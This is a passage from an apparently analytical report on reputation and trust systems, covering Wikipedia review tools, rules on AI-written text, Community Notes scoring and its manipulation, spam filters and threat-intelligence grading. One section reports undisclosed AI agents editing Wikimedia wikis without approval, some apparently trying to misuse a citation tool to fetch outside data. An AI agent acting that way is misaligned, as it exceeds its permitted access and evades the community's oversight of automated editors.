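| Total edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

The first row shows that the system did its main job, since readers saw far fewer bad edits from the two groups subject to review. The third row shows that the prospect of review did not clearly improve newcomers' edits. An operator who introduces such a queue can expect it to hide bad entries but not to reduce the work of finding them.

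The drawback, shown in the last row, is that people without accounts made fewer edits. If they had been making 10,000 a month with a standard deviation of 2,000, a drop of 0.63 standard deviations would mean about 1,260 fewer, or 13 percent. Tran and colleagues write that this result is not significant after correcting for multiple hypotheses, but its p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625. The evidence for a discouraging effect on this group is therefore stronger than they suggest. First-time registered users showed no such effect.

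Tran and colleagues conclude that fears about lost participation may be exaggerated, but their data do not rule out a moderate loss. The analysis could reliably detect only immediate changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the estimated fall in total edits was 0.32. The monthly trend in total edits also worsened by 0.064 standard deviations, which would add up to a further 0.8 over a year, although this change in trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The study had no comparison group of editions without FlaggedRevs, so other events could also have affected the trend.

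The researchers also checked whether almost two million newcomers who made their first edit within 90 days of the change edited again within 60 days. The system reduced the return rate only slightly. Whether the first edit was published was a much stronger predictor of return. The model's coefficients imply that, with FlaggedRevs in place, about 89 percent of registered newcomers returned if the system had published their first edit, compared with 67 percent if it had not. As in the study by Halfaker and colleagues, some of this gap probably reflects differences between the newcomers.

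The burden on contributors depends heavily on the number of reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days, which could make an urgent correction useless. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, stopped introducing FlaggedRevs to further editions because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

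### Flags on edits instead of editors

Volunteers who check recent edits cannot read them all, so they often look first at those by people without an account or a profile page. These people's edits are scrutinized closely, while damage by established editors may go unnoticed. In *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker tested whether flagging individual edits changes this.

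One study examined a Wikipedia tool that flags an edit when a model's estimate of damage passes a set threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for the flag, so if volunteers revert many more of those just above it, the flag is the likely reason.

The flags led to more reverts, and the effect was largest for established editors. They also made reverts less likely to be undone later, which suggests that volunteers were not simply rejecting good work because the software had marked it. The flags made treatment more equal mainly by exposing bad edits from trusted editors rather than by sparing newcomers, who could face as many reverts as before.

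A score for each edit can still include distrust of a group. Wikipedia's models have used facts about the editor, such as whether they have an account and how old it is, along with facts about the text, so two identical edits can receive different scores. This may improve predictions on average, but volunteers who see the score beside the editor's name and trust the edit less because of both are counting the editor's status twice. The designer should either leave that status out of the score or tell volunteers that the score already includes it.

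### Reputation from surviving text

An alternative is to score each author individually by what happens to their work. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) proposes a way to do this without asking anyone for ratings. Authors gain reputation when later editors preserve their changes and lose it when those changes are quickly undone.

The system measures how long added text survives. It also measures whether an edit moved the article toward its later form. With d for the distance between two versions, which is roughly the amount of text that differs, the score of an edit is

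(d(before, later) − d(after, later)) / d(before, after).

Suppose an author adds ten words. If a later version keeps all ten and changes nothing else, the score is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. If it removes them all, the score is (0 − 10) / 10 = −1. If it keeps six, the score is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

The slides *Content-Driven Author Reputation and Text Trust for the Wikipedia* describe a test of whether an author's reputation predicts the survival of their edits. Reputation at the time of an edit depends only on earlier events, whereas the edit's survival depends only on later ones, so if reputation predicts survival, it contains information about future work. Adler and de Alfaro applied this test to all of the French and Italian Wikipedias, with about 5.6 million page versions. Changes by authors with low reputations were considerably more likely than average to disappear soon afterward, and human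 judges more often considered them poor.

The system's predictions were much weaker among registered authors alone. Everyone without an account shared the same low reputation, so part of the system's success came from a crude distinction between authors with accounts and those without. The system had little other information about newcomers. Because accounts are free, new authors also had to start with low reputations, close to those of vandals.

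Survival is also an imperfect sign of truth, because editors can keep a popular error and remove an unwelcome fact. Any score based on agreement has this problem. But preserving text takes less coordination than exchanging ratings, and approval is harder to fake when the evidence is the article's history. A later version of the system came with a proof that authors gain no extra reputation by splitting a contribution into parts or across several accounts, a protection that subjective logic lacks.

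### Choosing what to check by group

The Wikipedia and Fandom studies are hard to compare directly because they cover different sites, years and measures. Still, the Fandom wikis lost many good contributions by refusing a whole group, and the block on Tor excluded people whose work was often normal. FlaggedRevs distinguished between groups in much the same way but let a person judge each edit, and it did less measured harm.

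This makes sense in terms of odds. Suppose 30 percent of edits by people without accounts are bad, compared with 5 percent of edits by established members. Suppose also that a check is 20 times as likely to flag a bad edit as a good one, and 20 times as likely to pass a good edit as a bad one.

| Probability that an edit is bad | No account | Established member |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 0.30 | 0.05 |
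| After a clean result | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| After a warning | 0.90 | 0.51 |

An edit that passes the check is safer from someone without an account than an unchecked edit from an established member. Blocking everyone without an account would reject 70 good edits for every 30 bad ones, though the check could have told most of them apart. Group membership is still useful for deciding what to check first, and after a warning, when an established member's edit deserves a second look.

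The argument depends on editors being able to check edits reliably and without too much work. If a false statement takes an hour to investigate and a contributor can produce hundreds a day, editors can't judge every edit. Wikipedia's editors have faced this problem with text from language models.

### AI-written text

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual seven-day discussion. One editor told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem if editors can't delete it just as quickly. To skip the discussion, an administrator needs evidence such as phrases in which a chatbot addresses its user ("Here is your article about…"), according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new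 rapid deletion policy*. The rule targets text that nobody appears to have reviewed, so administrators still judge each article individually.

Later rules cover AI-written text in general. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, which Willison (2025) dates to November 24, 2025, told editors not to generate new articles from scratch. In March 2026, more than 40 editors discussed a broader ban and overwhelmingly supported it, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new guideline also forbids using a language model to write or rewrite parts of existing articles, because such text often violates several of the site's core content policies (SiliconANGLE, *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content*, 2026). Editors may still use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing,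 as long as it adds no content, and to translate articles if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

Enforcing a ban on a method requires some way to tell who used it. According to TechYes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*, style alone does not justify restricting an editor under the guideline, because some people naturally write like a language model. Editors also have to consider whether the text follows the site's content policies. In practice, enforcing the ban therefore still means checking the text, at least until an editor has an established record of AI use.

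Checking can be slow because AI-written text often looks well sourced. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes the experience of Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and experts write for Wikipedia. Its staff did not object to AI use if the content was accurate, but they found it difficult to tell whether it was. In June 2026, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales acknowledged that newer models invent fewer facts but still called the problem "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reports in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*.

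English Wikipedia now reverses the usual burden of proof for editors with a history of AI use. Under its guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, volunteers may revert a series of such an editor's changes without reviewing each one. The changes must match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely AI-generated, and the person removing them must link to a discussion that justifies the removal. If the editor is blocked, any appeal must be over. Volunteers can also propose an article for deletion if such an editor is its only significant author. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions apply and deletes the article.

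Anyone may restore the removed material, but they must first check the content and its sources and accept responsibility for it. Suppose an editor made 100 such changes and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 25 hours, while reverting them as a group might take one. If 40 of the changes were good, the wiki loses them unless somebody thinks each is worth 15 minutes of checking. That loss is acceptable when most of a person's work is unreliable, but not when a few bad edits have led to suspicion of the rest. The requirement for a matching pattern limits such cases.

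### AI agents as editors

Wikipedia has accepted automated editors since 2002, but their operators must disclose them and get the community's approval first. In early March 2026, editors encountered an AI agent called TomWikiAssist and blocked it. According to Gizmodo, its operator, Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running it. He admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Knowing the operator matters because that person can change the agent's instructions at any time.

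The Wikimedia Foundation found a larger case in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents the Foundation attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis without disclosure or approval. Some edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The Bot Mutiny report *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers and that almost all were tests. The edits are therefore weak evidence of how well Wikipedia's editors would catch false statements from such agents in ordinary articles.

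Undisclosed AI agents expose a weakness in any rule for a category of contributors. An approved bot has a known operator and a limited task, while an undisclosed agent looks like any other newcomer. If volunteers respond by trusting all newcomers less, they also penalize honest people. The Wikimedia Foundation has asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify. This would help with agents whose operators cooperate, but volunteers would still have to recognize the others by their edits.

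## Community Notes, spam filters and threat-intelligence sharing

Wikipedia's editors mostly judge one edit at a time. When reports arrive too fast for that, a system needs a rule for how much weight to give each sender. Community Notes, the program for adding corrections to posts on X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Collaborative spam filters give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports matched those of trusted members. Organisations that share information about cyberattacks mostly use their own judgment to grade each other.

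### How Community Notes scores a note

X, then called Twitter, started the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes about misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The scoring method, which Wojcik and colleagues described in *Birdwatch* (2022), models the rating that person u gives to note n as

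rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater's viewpoint, f(u), is a number the software learns from past ratings. It usually reflects political leaning, with opposite signs for opposite sides. The note's slant on the same scale is f(n), and i(n) is the helpfulness that the other terms cannot explain. The software uses matrix factorization to find the values that best fit all the ratings at once. To appear publicly, a note needs an i(n) of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

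For a single note, this amounts to plotting its ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fitting a straight line. The slope is the note's slant, and the line's height at a viewpoint of zero, minus the raters' usual generosity, is its helpfulness score. Suppose two notes each receive eight Helpful and two Not Helpful ratings from people with viewpoints of −0.5 and 0.5. For the first note, four of the five raters on each side approve, so the line is flat at 0.8. For the second, all eight supporters are on one side and both critics are on the other, so the line climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at a viewpoint of zero. If the raters' usual generosity is 0.3, the first note scores 0.5 and the second 0.2, although both have 80 percent approval.

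The method also shrinks the scores of notes with few ratings. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that it multiplies the score of a note with k ratings by about k / (k + 9), as if every note began with nine ratings of zero. With ten ratings, the first note scores only 0.26, and it needs a total of 36 equally good ratings to reach 0.40. Because the score is a kind of average, a Helpful rating from someone who likes nearly every note can push a note below the threshold.

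Published notes seem to be accurate and effective. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 97 percent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and other research in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. But X publishes only about one note in ten, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its audience has already seen it.

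Many unpublished notes have support but too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main method's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44 percent had received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. The measures include the support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75 percent of the notes that X had published, typically 0.9 hours sooner, and added 35,945 others. Randomly sampled raters judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's method had published. These ratings are evidence of approval, but nobody checked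 whether the added notes were true.

### Suppressing and promoting notes

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the method left only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as on X, it usually left more than 40 percent unpublished, even though every rater was still honest. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80 percent of those it published were unhelpful.

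They then added raters who marked down any note they considered good enough to publish. These raters did not coordinate, but once they made up about 12 percent of the total, the method published no helpful notes. X's software filters out people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This worked while hostile raters were few, but at 12 percent they had changed the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked inaccurate. Scoring contributors by agreement usually has this weakness.

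Coordinated raters who marked down only one side's notes began to have an effect when they made up about 5 percent of all raters. At about 20 percent, they blocked all of that side's helpful notes and left the other side's almost untouched. When honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by the notes' slant, as little as 5 percent was enough for near-total suppression. An operator might notice such a campaign because the share of targeted notes that the method published fell from about 20 percent to 1 percent.

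X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5 percent is about 58,000 people. Manipulating one note is far easier. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X, estimated how many extra ratings would lift a note over the 0.40 threshold if they appeared to come from both sides. Fewer than ten would be enough for 7 to 11 percent of the notes that scored below the median, and for 27 to 32 percent of all notes below the threshold. No note that scored low enough to count as Not Helpful could be lifted with so few. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts.

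The estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side. The last rule does little against this attack, since the attacker's accounts already appear to be on both sides. The estimate also leaves out the ratings of honest people who see the note once it is public and may vote it down again.

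In response, X added a check based on sampling. The software calculates a second score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and withholds the note if this differs too much from the score based on all ratings. If X asks one contributor in 100, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample. The check takes away the attacker's main advantage, choosing where to vote. But it can only stop notes from appearing, so it can't restore helpful notes that hostile raters have suppressed. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring method that can publish notes with fewer ratings, which should recover some of the notes lost to the stricter checks.

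### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. AI writers can propose notes but not rate them, so people still decide what appears. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, at least 98 percent must be free of abuse, and enough must resemble notes that raters have liked. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes for rating.

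Early results for AI-written notes were mixed. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that AI wrote 7.4 percent of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18 percent of these became Helpful, more than double the human rate. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer and found that 13 percent of its notes became Helpful, compared with 18 percent of the human notes in their sample. Their writer submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score under the formula.

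AI has since taken over much of the writing. In June 2026 one system, the Community Notes team's Community Writer, produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated Helpful. Its notes received only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes has risen by 86 percent since AI writers were introduced. Human writers still matter, since 30 percent of the posts with a Helpful note had no AI-written proposal.

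Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* warned that AI writers could worsen the backlog of unrated notes, because only people can rate notes. The quotas and deletions address this. A harder problem is that the Community Writer learns from what raters liked in the past, so it gets better at winning approval even if its notes don't become more accurate. When one system writes half of the published notes, raters who share one of its blind spots will repeatedly approve the same mistake.

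### Vipul's Razor and Cloudmark

Spam filters had to deal with large volumes of easily produced text much earlier. In 1998 Vipul Ved Prakash released Vipul's Razor, a free program that let the first few recipients of a spam message warn everyone else. He co-founded Cloudmark in 2001 to develop the idea, and he and Adam O'Donnell explained the design in *Fighting Spam with Reputation Systems* (ACM Queue, 2005).

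When a user reports a message as spam, the software reduces it to a few short fingerprints and sends them to a server. The server's Trust Evaluation System accepts the report only if several trusted members confirm it. It then adds the fingerprints to a catalog, and every other user's software filters messages that match. Users can also report that a message is not spam.

Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a system that scores each message by the reputations of the people who reported it, then updates those reputations based on how accurately each person has identified unwanted mail. As in EigenTrust, influence spreads from already trusted members. A newcomer cannot block a message alone, but gains influence when trusted members later confirm their reports.

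Few available measurements show how well this worked. *Trusting Spam Reporters*, which proposes a similar filter, notes that few details of how Prakash and O'Donnell's system operated were public. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging how quickly newcomers' reports gained weight, or how large a colluding group the filter could withstand.

Prakash and O'Donnell discuss rewording more than any other attack. Rewording also defeated the independence rules in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. Spammers vary each copy of a message so that it no longer matches the catalog. Cloudmark used six fingerprinting methods, each meant to give all variants of a message the same fingerprint. A method that is too loose will also match legitimate mail. When people report both spam and legitimate messages with the same fingerprint, the system treats the fingerprint as contested and stops filtering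 by it. This protects innocent senders, but it may also help a spammer with enough trusted accounts to vouch for a message.

A spam filter that waits for reports from trusted users can still block most copies of a very large mailing. Suppose one recipient in 100 reports a spam message, one reporter in ten is trusted, and the filter needs five trusted reports. It will start blocking after about 5,000 deliveries, which is 0.5 percent of a mailing to a million people. Requiring 20 trusted reports would raise this to only 2 percent. But a fraudulent message sent to 2,000 people would attract about two trusted reports, too few to meet either threshold.

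Prakash and O'Donnell were skeptical about scoring mail senders instead. The technology of the time could usually identify only the server a message came from, so everyone on a server shared its reputation, including people whose neighbors were unknowingly sending spam. The two expected sender scores to work for small, well-run organisations and for networks set up purely to send spam, but not for the large networks in between. A provenance cap on a broad channel similarly limits reliable sources along with unreliable ones.

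### The Admiralty code

Organisations that share threat intelligence tell each other about signs of attack, such as the network address of a computer that spreads malicious software. Many use the Admiralty code to describe how far they trust an item. British naval intelligence developed the code during the Second World War, and Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe it as widely used in defence and security since the 1940s.

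The code has separate scales for the source and the information. *Intelligence source and information reliability* describes a source scale that runs from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for one with a history of invalid information. F means there is too little information to judge the source. On the information scale, 1 means independent sources have confirmed the claim, and 2 means it is probably true. A surprising claim from an excellent source might be rated A4, and a well-confirmed claim from a known liar might be rated E1.

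Separate grades preserve two facts that a single score would blend, and the F grade distinguishes a source with no known record from one with a bad record. But the definitions leave much to the analyst's judgment. Sources graded C and D have both "provided valid information in the past", and differ only in whether the analyst has "doubts" or "significant doubts". Since the code gives no success rate for either grade, two analysts with the same evidence could easily choose differently, and a reader cannot convert a C into a probability. A grade of 1 also requires the analyst to know that the confirming sources are independent, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

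Even consistent grades help only if analysts use them. Two experiments tested whether analysts take new information about a source's reliability into account. The analysts seemed less likely to change their judgment much when they had a lot to read.

### Scores that decay and ceilings on confidence

MISP, a free program that many organisations use to exchange threat intelligence, shows how such grades can feed into a formula. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, start from a base score between 0 and 100:

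base score = W × tags + (100 − W) × source confidence.

The tags are labels that the contributor attaches to an entry, such as an Admiralty grade or "usually confident", and they are converted to a number from 0 to 1. Source confidence, also from 0 to 1, is how much the receiving organisation trusts the contributor. The setting W determines how much each counts.

Adding a source's confidence score to the certainty it claims for an entry lets contributors partly make up for a bad reputation by claiming high certainty. With W at 50, a source with a confidence of 0.2 that labels its entry completely certain gets a base score of 60. Taking the lower of the two numbers, as a provenance cap does, would give it 20. Mokaddem and colleagues left it to future research to learn source confidence from a contributor's record and to study members who deliberately share false information.

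The score then falls with the time t since anyone last reported seeing the threat:

score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1 / δ)).

The score reaches zero at time τ, and δ controls the shape of the decline. A new sighting restores the base score. Network addresses need a short lifetime because attackers abandon them and innocent customers may receive them next. The fingerprint of a malicious file stays valid for much longer. However, the formula treats all sightings alike, so a hostile member could keep a false entry from expiring by repeatedly claiming to have seen it.

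Operators should check the published settings before copying them. Mokaddem and colleagues set δ to 0.55 so that the score of a network address with a seven-day lifetime would halve after 48 hours. With the formula as printed, a score of 80 falls only to 72 in that time, and halving it requires a δ of about 1.8. They seem to have confused δ with 1 / δ.

They also fitted the formula to 583,783 web addresses from phishing campaigns. Most addresses were active for less than a week, so they chose a lifetime of five days and wanted the score to halve after three. In a two-month simulation, about 40 percent of the removals came while the address was still in use. The same confusion may have contributed to these early removals, because with their δ of 1.3, the printed formula leaves only a third of the score after three days instead of half.

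OpenCTI, another sharing platform, limits the confidence each contributor can assign to an entry. According to its *Reliability and Confidence*, an administrator sets a maximum confidence level between 0 and 100 for every user, group and automated feed, and can vary it by type of entry. When two levels could apply to an entry, the platform uses the lower one, as a provenance cap does.

A user also cannot change or delete an entry whose confidence is above their own ceiling. This prevents careless or hostile users from overwriting well-supported knowledge, but it also means that a junior analyst who finds an error in such an entry has to persuade someone with a higher ceiling to correct it.

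OpenCTI records the reliability of sources separately but merges the credibility of information into its single confidence number. Its documentation explains that most teams lack the maturity and staff to use both Admiralty scales.

### What threat feeds contain

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) measured the quality of 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of malicious files over almost eight months in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. The feeds overlapped little. Of the addresses listed for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73 percent appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 percent for addresses listed for guessing passwords and over 97 percent for the other four kinds of threat.

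The feeds also missed most scanners. The researchers used a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused network addresses where almost any visitor is suspicious. It recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months, and all the scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2 percent of them. They listed only about 10 percent of the scanners that contacted at least 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day. But the telescope had recorded 85 percent of the addresses in the feeds, so most of those entries were probably right.

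Some errors were still serious. Twenty-one feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, and a company that blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from those sites. Thirty-three feeds listed at least one address that could not have received traffic at the time, though one spam feed may have done so on purpose.

Paying for a feed does not seem to solve poor coverage. *A different cup of TI* found little overlap between paid feeds too, and when two vendors did list the same threat, one listed it a month later on average. In 14 interviews, customers seemed less worried about poor coverage than about wasting their analysts' time, and they judged feeds mostly by informal impressions.

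Low overlap between feeds undermines any rule that relies on agreement. A company that acted only on addresses in at least two feeds would discard 73 to 97 percent of the entries, depending on the kind of threat. Even the remaining entries might not be independently confirmed. One password-guessing feed shared 93 percent of its addresses with a larger feed, which had listed most of them first. The smaller feed may have copied the larger one, although Li and colleagues could not prove it.

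### Newcomers, collusion and lost information

Honest newcomers gain influence soonest in Community Notes, because a qualified rater's vote counts without years of history. For the same reason, a few easily obtained accounts can affect a single note. Cloudmark's newcomers have to build a record first, which slows attackers but does not stop them. A spammer can earn trust by being the first to report their own mailings, although those mailings are then blocked. In a threat-intelligence pool, newcomers depend on someone deciding to trust them, and the MISP and OpenCTI rules do not automatically raise their standing when they turn out to be right.

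Colluders need different resources in each system. On X they need accounts that appear to disagree, and in a spam filter several accounts with good records. In a pool where members grade sources by judgment, one account may be enough if it belongs to a respected member. Mokaddem and colleagues give the example of a reputable organisation that attackers have taken over. MISP's members can lower their confidence in that organisation, but only after somebody notices the takeover.

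How much information each system loses depends mainly on how many people can judge an entry. Spam reaches many people, who recognize it at a glance, so requiring several trusted reports delays the filter only briefly. Reading a Community Note and checking its sources takes longer, and many good notes never get enough ratings. Only one organisation may see a threat indicator, in which case a second report will never arrive.

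Most entries in a technical knowledge base are probably more like threat indicators than spam. The Stripe entry might attract hundreds of confirmations, but only one source may have reported a quirk in a rarely used library. For such an entry, starting with a low cap on confidence and raising it as other sources agree loses less information than requiring agreement from the start.
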